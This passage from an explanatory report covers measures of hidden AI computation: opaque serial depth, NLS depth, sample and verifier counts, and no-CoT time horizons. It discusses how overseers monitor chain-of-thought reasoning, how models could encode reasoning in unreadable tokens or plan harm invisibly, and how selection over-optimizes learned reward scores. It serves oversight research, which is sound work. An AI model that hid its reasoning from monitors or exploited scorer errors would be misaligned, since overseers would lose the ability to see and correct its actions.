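A critical path includes every dependent step, whether or not the step produces readable text. Opaque serial depth, the length of the longest stretch without a readable step, is more useful for monitoring. In the baseline case, the critical path is 40,000 layers long, but a token appears after every 40 layers, so the opaque serial depth is 40 layers.

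Layers are an awkward unit, however, because it is unclear whether a normalization step counts as one, and an attention layer involves more sequential operations than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead use circuit depth, a measure from computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require.

### Google DeepMind's definition

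A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, connected by wires that each carry one number and never loop back. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by addition, multiplication or a similar operation, such as taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number, such as a square root or an exponential.

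Because no gate takes more than two inputs, adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up. For example, eight numbers take three levels, which reduce them to four sums, then two, then one.

Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest:

depth of a network = the smallest depth of any circuit of polynomial size that computes the same function

"Polynomial size" means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters. Without that limit, any network would count as shallow, because a huge lookup table could store its output for every possible input.

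To calculate opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues join all of a model's forward passes into one large circuit and mark some points in it, called nodes, as readable. The prompt and the final output are always readable, and so is every written token in an ordinary transformer. A search works backwards from each readable node and stops whenever it reaches another one. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest stretch the search finds.

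There is no practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. But any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound, and the network's own operations form such a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Stage | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
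| First hidden layer | multiply by a weight (1), replace negative results with zero (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four products (2), replace negative results with zero (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The neurons in a layer work in parallel, so widening a layer adds little depth. With eight neurons in each hidden layer, both sums would need one more level and the depth would be 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would make the depth 13.

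### Depths for real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting only input and output tokens as readable. They also wrote a program that calculates a bound automatically from a model's code. These are the results at each model's maximum context length:

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
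| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Context length has very little effect on serial depth. For the 1B model, the hand calculation gives a depth of 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T gates for a context of T tokens, so doubling the context adds eight gates. The increase is eight because only four of the model's layers attend to the whole context, and each of them sums over it twice.

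The calculator overestimates depth by about 28 percent because it misses shortcuts. For example, it may count adding a constant to a sum as a separate step, although the constant could be one more term in the sum. The calculator runs in seconds, whereas checking a hand calculation for a new design can take hours.

It also needs only a model's design, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues could try it on a mixture-of-experts model without training one. The model, with 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters active, had a depth of 4,096, much less than Gemma 3 12B's 11,268. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones. That is plausible, because the experts in a layer run in parallel and add parameters without adding depth. But the model also had fewer layers than Gemma, 28 compared with 48, which accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the 2.75-fold difference. Its context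 was shorter too, at 512 tokens compared with 128,000, though that matters much less.

The same calculator later gave the opposite ranking. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth of 21,235 for a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a 31-billion-parameter dense one. The mixture-of-experts figure is too high because the calculator counts the operations that sort tokens by expert and later restore their order, which are there purely for efficiency. Neither comparison settles whether mixture-of-experts models are shallower.

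### What shallow circuits cannot do

The case for measuring depth rests on the belief that some problems cannot be solved in a few steps, however many operations happen at each step. One example is deciding whether any route connects two towns on a road map. Exploring all the roads in parallel greatly reduces the number of rounds needed, but the known methods still need more rounds as the map grows.

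TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. These circuits may use gates with any number of inputs, including gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers that have a fixed number of layers and answer immediately can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) notes the common conjecture that the map problem lies outside TC⁰. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example that matters more for safety, which is planning a series of actions with uncertain results. Theorists also believe that low-depth circuits cannot do this in general.

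Written steps lift this limit. If one pass is a shallow circuit, T passes form a stack of T shallow circuits, each able to use everything written so far. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that a transformer with T written steps can do what a circuit of about T gates can do, where each gate may itself be a TC⁰ circuit. On the map problem, the model could write down the towns it has reached and continue from there.

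These theorems don't provide a usable limit for a particular model because they describe what happens as inputs grow without bound while the number of layers stays fixed. A 40-layer model may handle every map that fits in its context. The conjectures are also hard to prove. For decades, theorists could prove only that the size of general circuits for problems like these must grow in proportion to the input. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers noticed what may be a stronger bound in a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication from November 2026. If the argument holds, the number of gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the list, but specialists have yet to confirm it.

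An 8-billion-parameter model in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) scored 59.9 percentage points higher with a chain of thought than without one. This fits the theory, but a chain of thought adds arithmetic as well as serial depth, so the gain alone doesn't show which helped.

### Redwood Research's version

DeepMind's definition leaves it to the user to decide which nodes are readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a fixed rule in September 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues published it as a paper in November. They call the result NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A node counts as readable if it meets four conditions:

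- The model first learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people can understand. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text.
- Developers have not since expanded the range of possible outputs. Virtually every token must have got its meaning from the original training or have a fixed meaning of its own, such as "end of text". The specially trained abstract tokens in *Thinking Without Words* fail this condition.
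- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.
- Training does not pass gradients, the signals used to adjust a model's weights, back through the node from later steps. Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions already imply this one, but they state it separately because it is so important.

The third condition prevents text that only encodes hidden states from counting as a readable step. Suppose developers trained a model to convert its hidden states into long passages of text and back again, with almost nothing lost, and inserted this conversion between reasoning steps. Although every step would end in text, Sheffield and colleagues would count the whole chain as opaque.

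Developers can apply the rule before training begins, because it depends only on the architecture, the training plan and how they intend to run the model. It also covers whole systems, including groups of agents and any memory they keep, but not the people or computers they interact with. If agents exchange messages and keep notes in ordinary text, the system is only as deep as one forward pass at the maximum context length. If they store hidden states and read them later, the depth adds up along the longest chain of stored states.

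Redwood's gates are more powerful than DeepMind's. Each can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ of them. Sheffield and colleagues prefer a fixed limit because a polynomial one is meaningful only for a family of ever larger networks. The circuit may round numbers differently from the original model, but a shallower model that only matches the original's benchmark scores doesn't count as equivalent.

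For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens, they give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The formula mostly counts the levels needed for long sums. In each layer, three sums run over the model's width, and a fourth runs over a list four times as long, which takes two more levels. A sum within one attention head (one of several parts that attention is divided into) usually covers 128 numbers and takes seven levels. Everything else takes eight levels, and the two, seven and eight add up to 17. The remaining term is for attention over the context.

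The reference model has 40 layers and a width of 4,096. With a context of 4,096 tokens, both logarithms equal 12:

40 × (4 × 12 + 12 + 17) = 40 × 77 = 3,080

A context of a million tokens would raise this depth to 3,400, doubling the width would raise it to 3,240, and doubling the number of layers would double it. In the baseline case, the chain of 1,000 passes can be about 3 million gates deep. Writing another 1,000 tokens would double that depth but add only about 40 gates to the longest opaque stretch.

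### Two figures for one model

Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490, although they analyse the same model at the same context length:

| Part of Gemma 3 1B | DeepMind | Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 22 layers with attention over 512 tokens | 169 | 73 |
| Each of 4 layers with attention over the full context | 181 | 79 |
| Input and output | 48 | 32 |
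| Total | 4,490 | 1,954 |

Redwood's gates allow two of the savings. Gemma's activations, the numbers passed between its operations, are 16 bits long, so two fit into one 32-bit value. The first level of a sum can therefore combine four numbers instead of two. One gate can also perform several operations on the same pair of numbers, such as multiplying each by a weight, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero.

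Sheffield and colleagues also run more operations in parallel. Normalization divides a list of numbers by a measure of their overall size. In DeepMind's calculation, each normalization step must finish before the next operation starts, and these steps make up 82 of the 169 gates in a typical layer. In Redwood's calculation, the next matrix multiplication starts immediately, alongside the computation of the divisor, and the division happens afterwards.

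Both figures are upper bounds, and further optimization could probably lower either. Sheffield and colleagues therefore advise companies with secret designs to report depth as a multiple of a public model's, after optimizing both calculations in the same way and to a similar degree. OpenAI, for example, has described its Astra model's depth as within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The Gemma figures suggest that reporting a ratio works well, because the ratio is similar under each method. Gemma 3 27B is 2.60 times as deep as the 1B model by DeepMind's hand calculation, 2.59 times by its calculator and 2.70 times by Redwood's formula.

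### Slow growth

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the number of active parameters to the power of 0.26. At that rate, a model with ten times as many active parameters would be 1.8 times as deep.

They extend this into a rough forecast that depth will increase by about 22 percent a year, doubling every three to four years, if training computation keeps increasing fivefold each year. The forecast relies on an influential rule for using training computation efficiently, under which a model's active parameters grow as the square root of that computation. Depth would then grow as the eighth root of training computation.

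The forecast assumes that developers keep building standard transformers and scaling them in the same proportions. A measure that changes slowly under these conditions is useful because a sudden jump would indicate a change of design. Looped transformers and latent reasoning could both cause such a jump.

### Which steps count as readable

The largest uncertainty in opaque serial depth comes from the choice of readable nodes. DiffusionGemma, Google's text diffusion model, passes two things from one denoising step to the next: a draft made of tokens, and a list of numbers for each position that blends the tokens the model considers likely there. If those intermediate states are opaque, Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The higher figure assumes 48 denoising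 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce it to about a third.)

Engels and colleagues then tested whether people could read the states. They limited the blend at each position to its eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability of at least 3 percent, and the model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. With the probability cutoff, most of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at that position or nearby. This is good evidence for the lower figure, although they acknowledge that it isn't conclusive and that a model with different training might use its intermediate states differently.

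DiffusionGemma still counts as deep under Redwood's rule, because the blends are not tokens and the model did not learn them from human text. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that methods for interpreting hidden states can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expect such methods to work less well on larger models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more permissive and would count blends of tokens in general as readable, as long as the model's training had not changed.

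DeepMind suggests two ways to decide whether a node is readable. One is to test whether someone can use the node's contents to answer questions about the model's reasoning, including deliberately difficult ones. The other is to examine what training rewarded the node for. Being rewarded for imitating human text is a reason to think the node is readable, but being rewarded only for useful results is not. The first method requires a trained model and has to be repeated for each new one. Redwood's rule is better suited to a limit that a company sets in advance, though it sometimes classifies a fairly readable model as opaque.

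A readable node shows the state of a computation at one point, but not necessarily how the model reached it. If one draft from a diffusion model contains the answer 8 and the next contains 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but may not be able to tell why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a chain of thought often also includes the reasons, an advantage that opaque serial depth doesn't capture.

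### Depth from trivial operations

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth for a model of its type. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly normalizes a set of 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 gates to the longest path, for a total of 12,200. By Redwood's formula, an entire standard transformer with 61 layers, a width of 8,192 and a million-token context would have a depth of about 5,400.

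Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition. The procedure uses 16 numbers and no learned weights, so it can't do any reasoning worth monitoring. One remedy would be gates with two 256-bit inputs, which could take all 16 numbers and do the whole procedure in one step. But the definition would then have to treat the model's weights as inputs, because otherwise a learned component with few inputs and outputs could also shrink to a single gate. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a better measure might give more weight to paths that use more FLOPs.

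Even without the procedure, the model's serial depth would be well above that of a comparable standard transformer. Sheffield and colleagues find that the deepest remaining path is only 25 percent shorter. Since the original path has at least 12,200 gates, the remaining one must have more than 9,000.

Moonshot's Kimi-K3 is a harder case because its form of attention updates a running summary of earlier tokens, which makes it deeper than a standard transformer of its size. Sheffield and colleagues consider this extra depth a real but modest concern, less worrying than the same depth from additional layers. Both distortions are small compared with the effect of removing readable tokens altogether, which could multiply the depth by the number of reasoning steps.

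### Garbled text

A model's reasoning can become hard to read during training without any change in its NLS depth. The tokens still come from the original vocabulary, so they count as readable even if nobody can follow them. Sheffield and colleagues chose this definition because developers can't know before training how legible the text will be. They also worry that requiring legible text would encourage companies to train models to write reasoning that looks clear but doesn't reflect how the models reach their answers.

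Low depth therefore guarantees only that long reasoning must pass through tokens. Korbak and colleagues qualify the original argument for monitoring in the same way, noting that the chain of thought contains the information but a model could use the tokens with meanings that people can't decode. Evidence on how closely depth is related to monitorability is limited. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in a family of small models, and more loops made the reasoning harder to monitor on some tasks but not on others.

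Sheffield and colleagues also discuss a direct check, in which another model paraphrases the reasoning at each step. If the original model performs just as well with the paraphrased text, it probably doesn't depend on hidden meanings in the wording. This check could supplement a depth figure, but it can only be run once the model exists.

### Total FLOPs in an opaque system

Depth also gives almost no information about width. A thousand copies of a model working in parallel and exchanging hidden states could have nearly the same opaque depth as one copy but do far more unreadable computation.

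Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, the maximum FLOPs of any opaque system. An opaque system is one or more models whose interactions don't pass through readable tokens. When the reference model fills a context of 4,096 tokens, the last token depends on hidden states from every earlier position, so all of that computation belongs to one opaque system. The formula for total arithmetic puts it at about 71 trillion FLOPs. Ten copies that work in parallel and exchange text remain separate systems of about 71 trillion FLOPs each, but if they exchange hidden states, they become one system of about 710 trillion.

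The FLOP total can't replace depth, because the reference model would use about the same 71 trillion FLOPs if it reasoned through the same number of steps in hidden states, even though its opaque depth would be thousands of times greater. The total also rises in proportion to the arithmetic each model uses, so it grows much faster than depth under ordinary scaling. Sheffield and colleagues mainly want to use it to detect very large jumps. They expect that building models that reason deeply in hidden states may take a lot of research and engineering, but connecting many of them through those states could then be very easy.

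## Counting samples and verifier calls

Counting samples (complete attempts at an answer) and verifier calls (uses of a checker to judge an attempt) directly measures a system's search through possible answers. FLOPs and serial depth don't show how many answers the system considered before it returned one. A system that writes 64 answers and keeps the best has clearly searched, but one that uses the same amount of arithmetic to write a single long answer may not have.

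Choosing the best of many candidates is a form of optimization. It shifts a system's output from the answers its model usually writes toward those that score highest, and a simple formula gives an upper bound on the size of that shift.

### Best-of-n and pass@k

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers independently, a scorer rates each one, and the system returns the highest-rated answer. The scorer is often a reward model, trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *FUSE* (2026) notes that developers have credited such methods with a large part in gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

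Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Researchers also call it coverage. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem at each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, so evaluators collect a larger pool of N attempts, count the c correct ones, and use the estimator that *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes as standard:

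pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. If two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is about 78 percent.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that results from n attempts per problem don't determine pass@k for any k above n without further assumptions, even with an unlimited number of problems. A model that fails a problem 16 times might have a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt or no chance at all. With 1,000 attempts, it would almost certainly solve the problem in the first case and never solve it in the second.

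### How far selection moves the answers

The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the system might return, divide its probability under the selecting system by its probability under the model alone, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers the system returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats it as the amount of optimization. For best-of-n:

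divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. The formula comes from ranking each possible answer by the probability u that a new answer would score lower. A single answer is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1, while the highest of n answers has probability density n × u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density. The factor n contributes log n. The average of log u is −1/n, so the factor u^(n−1) contributes −(n − 1)/n.

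With 64 samples, the bound is 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.17 nats (4.6 bits). Simply counting samples would give log₂ 64, or 6 bits. That would be correct if the system always returned an answer from the top sixty-fourth of the model's range, but more than a third of the time, none of the 64 samples falls there.

Each doubling of n in best-of-n sampling adds only about one bit of KL divergence from the original model. OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence.

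Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), however many samples it draws. The bound is close when the model is unlikely to write the same output twice, as with long texts, and the scorer gives every output a different score.

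A right-or-wrong checker gives many outputs the same score. If the reference model answers the seating question correctly a quarter of the time, perfect selection can at most restrict it to that quarter of its outputs. That amounts to log 4, or 1.39 nats, of selection, so the 64-sample figure of 3.17 nats would overstate it by more than a factor of two.

The divergence also limits how much quality can improve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if answer quality is normally distributed, a divergence of K nats can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For 64 samples, the limit is 2.5 standard deviations.

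The measure works less well for comparing different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning requires far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. They also point out that a model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without optimizing anything.

### Sixty-four chains and a grader

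Suppose the reference model writes 64 chains of 1,000 tokens each for the seating question, and a reward model of the same size scores each chain once. Besta and colleagues explain that a reward model needs only one forward pass per sequence because it outputs a single score.

| | Writing | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Samples or verifier calls | 64 | 64 |
| Arithmetic | about 1,040 trillion FLOPs | about 1,070 trillion FLOPs |
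| Forward passes | 64,000 | 64 |
| Longest chain | 40,000 layers | 40 layers |

Grading doubles the arithmetic, but if the system has enough chips to run all 64 chains in parallel, grading lengthens the critical path by only one pass, from 1,000 to 1,001.

Other verifiers use very different amounts of computation. If the grader wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each score, every call would take about 1,000 passes, and the whole job would use three times as much arithmetic as writing the answers alone. A process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer, may need several passes per answer, while a test suite needs none.

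### What more samples achieve

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed that repeated sampling can solve many more problems than a single attempt when a checker is available. They used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues in which the project's own tests judge each fix. An open DeepSeek model solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

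More samples don't help a model that has no realistic chance of success. On a set of competitive programming problems, 10,000 samples raised the coverage of Google's small Gemma-2B from 0.02 to 7.1 percent, but no model in the older Pythia family solved any of them.

The results were much worse on mathematics problems, where there was no automatic checker. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the coverage of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. To select a final answer, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common one, the one a reward model scored highest, and a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

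Later experiments have found the same gap. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the samples from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 60.32 to 68.93 percent, but the accuracy of the chosen answer rose only from 37.87 to 37.99 percent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers that a small Llama model gave to each of 500 mathematics problems. Coverage reached 88 percent, but majority voting levelled off at 45 percent after about 64 samples.

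Voting levels off because it converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer to the seating question, 3,600, in 30 percent of samples, but gives 4,320 in 40 percent because it counts only one of the two orders in which the enemies can sit together. With thousands of samples, the vote is almost certain to choose 4,320, even though at least one sample is almost certain to be right.

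Agents have the same difficulty with longer tasks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Pass@k rose by about half between one attempt and four, but no method of choosing among the attempts improved results as much. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally gave worse results than letting each model judge its own work. That comparison may overstate how well the models judge themselves, because Li and colleagues scored self-judgement only on correct attempts, so a model that approved everything it wrote would have done well.

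### Perfect and imperfect checkers

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so any proof it accepts is safe to return. If it rejects some valid ones, the system can keep sampling. A test suite may accept a program with a bug that none of the tests cover, and drawing more samples doesn't fix this gap in the tests.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that these false positives limit accuracy at any budget. If each attempt has a chance p of being correct and passing, and a chance f of being wrong and passing, then a system that resamples until something passes is right with probability:

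highest possible accuracy = p / (p + f)

The table applies this to a model that is right on 10 percent of attempts. The system returns the first answer that passes, or stops after 64 attempts if none passes. The checkers accept every correct answer, and their mistakes on different attempts are independent.

| Wrong answers that pass | Final accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 10.0 |
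| 1 in 100 | 92% | 9.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 5.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 18% | 1.8 |

The model and the limit on attempts are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the checker. The weaker checkers also use fewer samples and calls because they accept a sample sooner. A low count can therefore result from an easy problem or a bad checker.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of programming problems. They accepted any program that passed the original tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether it worked. Weaker models produced a higher share of false positives, and many of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. People wrote the tests, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open whether tests written by models would give the same result.

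They also calculated the best number of attempts when returning a wrong program carries a penalty. It was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. Attempts at easy problems tend to produce a passing program early, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a larger share of the passing programs are wrong. For a weak model, the best number of attempts can be zero if the penalty for a wrong program exceeds the reward for a correct one.

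Checkers can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Of the 122 competitive programming problems they could check, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

A better verifier can improve results more than extra samples. *Mid-Harness* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter agent that proposes several actions at each step of a computer task, and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol chooses among them. The agent completed 64.63 percent of tasks with four candidates per step and 68.03 percent with eight. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured 55.1 percent for the same agent working alone on what appears to be the same benchmark. Adding the verifier and three more candidates gained about 9.5 points, and doubling the candidates gained another 3.4. The verifier compared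 each step's candidates together, so the number of calls didn't rise with the number of samples. The verifier may also have contributed its own knowledge of how to do the tasks, which neither count measures.

Adding more verifiers helps less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent opinions that n correlated ones are worth:

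effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between pairs. They cite an experiment with nine judge models whose errors had a correlation of about 0.39, so the nine were worth roughly two independent votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software and found a correlation of about 0.52, so the five were worth about 1.6 independent votes. If a test suite accepts a buggy program, running it five times usually provides no more information than running it once.

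### Over-optimizing a learned score

With a reward model as the scorer, more selection can make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues studied this by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgement. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, selected answers with the smaller models, and checked the results against the large one. The true reward rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed:

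true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the scorer's errors offset that improvement. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so withstood more optimization.

The formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Best-of-n's divergence grows so slowly with the number of samples that, if the peak were at 64 samples, the system would need about 890,000 to lose the whole improvement.

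According to Aouad and colleagues, if a reward model is trained on M comparisons between answers, the best improvement that selection can achieve grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the divergence, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence passes log M, further sampling brings no further improvement. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of quality, up to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 samples per question. The formula fitted the results closely, but for the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth.

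A limit on divergence may also fail to prevent over-optimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that such a limit can work when large scoring errors are sufficiently rare. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large ones occur too often, some systems can reach arbitrarily high scores while their answers are no better than the original model's.

### Repetitive samples

Sixty-four samples may contain far fewer than 64 different ideas. In the extreme case, a model that always picks its most likely token writes the same chain 64 times. The count is still 64, and the model still does 64 times the arithmetic of one sample, but there is only one distinct chain to choose from. *UpSkill* (2026) suggests discounting correlated attempts to get an effective number, much as Bay and Yearick do for judges.

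Samples can be independent and still repetitive. Bay and Yearick compared five runs on the same mathematics problems and found almost no correlation between attempts beyond what each problem's difficulty explained. Yet the 256 answers to a typical problem were only as varied as about 13 equally common answers would be. It would therefore help to log distinct answers as well as the sample count, although two chains can reach the same answer by different routes.

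Training can also change how much a model can do with a given number of samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* reports that after reinforcement learning, a model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@256 falls. Under a cap of 256 samples, the trained model would then solve fewer problems than the original, even though it solves more with a single attempt.

### Tree search

Candidates in a tree search share their opening tokens. If the reference model writes 900 tokens and then 64 different endings of 100 tokens each, it writes 7,300 tokens in total. Writing 64 separate chains of 1,000 tokens would take 64,000, although the sample count is 64 in both cases. The tree search is also narrower, since a mistake in the first 900 tokens affects every candidate.

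The sample count is ambiguous when a system selects among partial answers during generation. Suppose the model writes an answer in ten blocks of 100 tokens and keeps the best of four versions of each block before continuing. This could count as four samples, as 40, or as the million or so paths that the choices could have produced. The model writes 4,000 tokens in total. Each choice adds at most 0.64 nats of divergence, for a total of at most 6.4, and best-of-n on complete answers would need about 1,600 samples to reach the same bound.

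The practical advantage is smaller than that. Beirami and colleagues note that selecting block by block generally achieves a similar balance of reward and divergence with an n about ten times smaller. Blockwise selection also requires a scorer that can judge unfinished answers, which is often harder than judging finished ones.

Some searches make few model calls. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (Lalan, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for inputs likely to expose bugs. It runs the inputs on many altered copies of a program, checks whether they reveal the changes, and uses the results to propose better inputs. On one benchmark of simple programs, about 62 percent of cases needed no additional model calls because inputs generated by fixed rules were already good enough. A sample count would miss the search in those cases entirely, but a log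 of verifier calls could include every run on an altered program.

### Search inside one chain

A more serious problem with the count is that a model can search within a single chain of thought, where it proposes an answer, checks it, finds a mistake and tries something else. If the reference model works through ten candidates this way, using 100 tokens to generate and check each one, this counts as one sample and no verifier calls. The same ten candidates would count as ten samples if they were in separate chains.

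Besta and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can greatly improve self-correction, so reasoning models normally do this kind of search. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish generating many solutions from refining one, but acknowledge that the line isn't always clear. A cap on samples would do little to limit a model that can write a very long chain.

Search within a chain also differs from parallel sampling because each candidate can build on the failure of the previous one. This makes the search deeper, and possibly more efficient, but the model has to recognize a good answer. When Li and colleagues made agents continue instead of stopping, accuracy usually rose for a while and then levelled off or fell. Agents sometimes got a task right with a small budget and wrong with a larger one. Li and colleagues think the growing history interferes with the original reasoning. However, each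 budget was a fresh run, so some of the changes were probably due to chance.

A second model could read the first model's chain of thought and count the candidates and verifier calls. The totals would depend on whether a half-finished idea counted as a candidate and whether "wait, that's wrong" counted as a verifier call. They would also miss any alternatives that the first model compared in its hidden states and never wrote down.

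## Measuring the work a model does without writing it down

FLOPs and serial depth include what happens in a model's hidden states, but they measure only the computation available for reasoning there. Further training can make a model much better at answering immediately without adding layers or changing any resource count. Another approach is to measure how hard a problem the model can solve when it is prevented from writing any reasoning.

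Sheffield and colleagues, who proposed NLS depth, acknowledge that such tests come closer to what overseers care about, which is whether a model could plan something harmful without any sign of it in the text. The number of gates between two tokens is only indirect evidence of that.

### No-CoT time horizons

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model can do without written reasoning by its no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

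The suite covers mathematics, science, puzzles, programming, hidden messages and sabotage detection. In the version that researchers later used for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 31 benchmarks require a one-token answer, which leaves no room for written reasoning. Another six require longer output, such as a program. The main estimates use only the one-token answers, which is sensible because a model could use the start of a longer output as working memory.

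Each problem has an estimate of how long a person would need, and the fit allows for uncertainty in those times. After correcting the scores for lucky guesses, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Refitting the curve to thousands of random resamples of the data gives an interval for h.

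GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The upper bound is 74 times the lower, so the measure is very coarse. Human time is also an awkward unit for a model, because a science question that takes a person ten minutes to work out may only require the model to recall one fact. Part of any horizon therefore reflects knowledge rather than hidden reasoning.

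### Ten invented benchmarks

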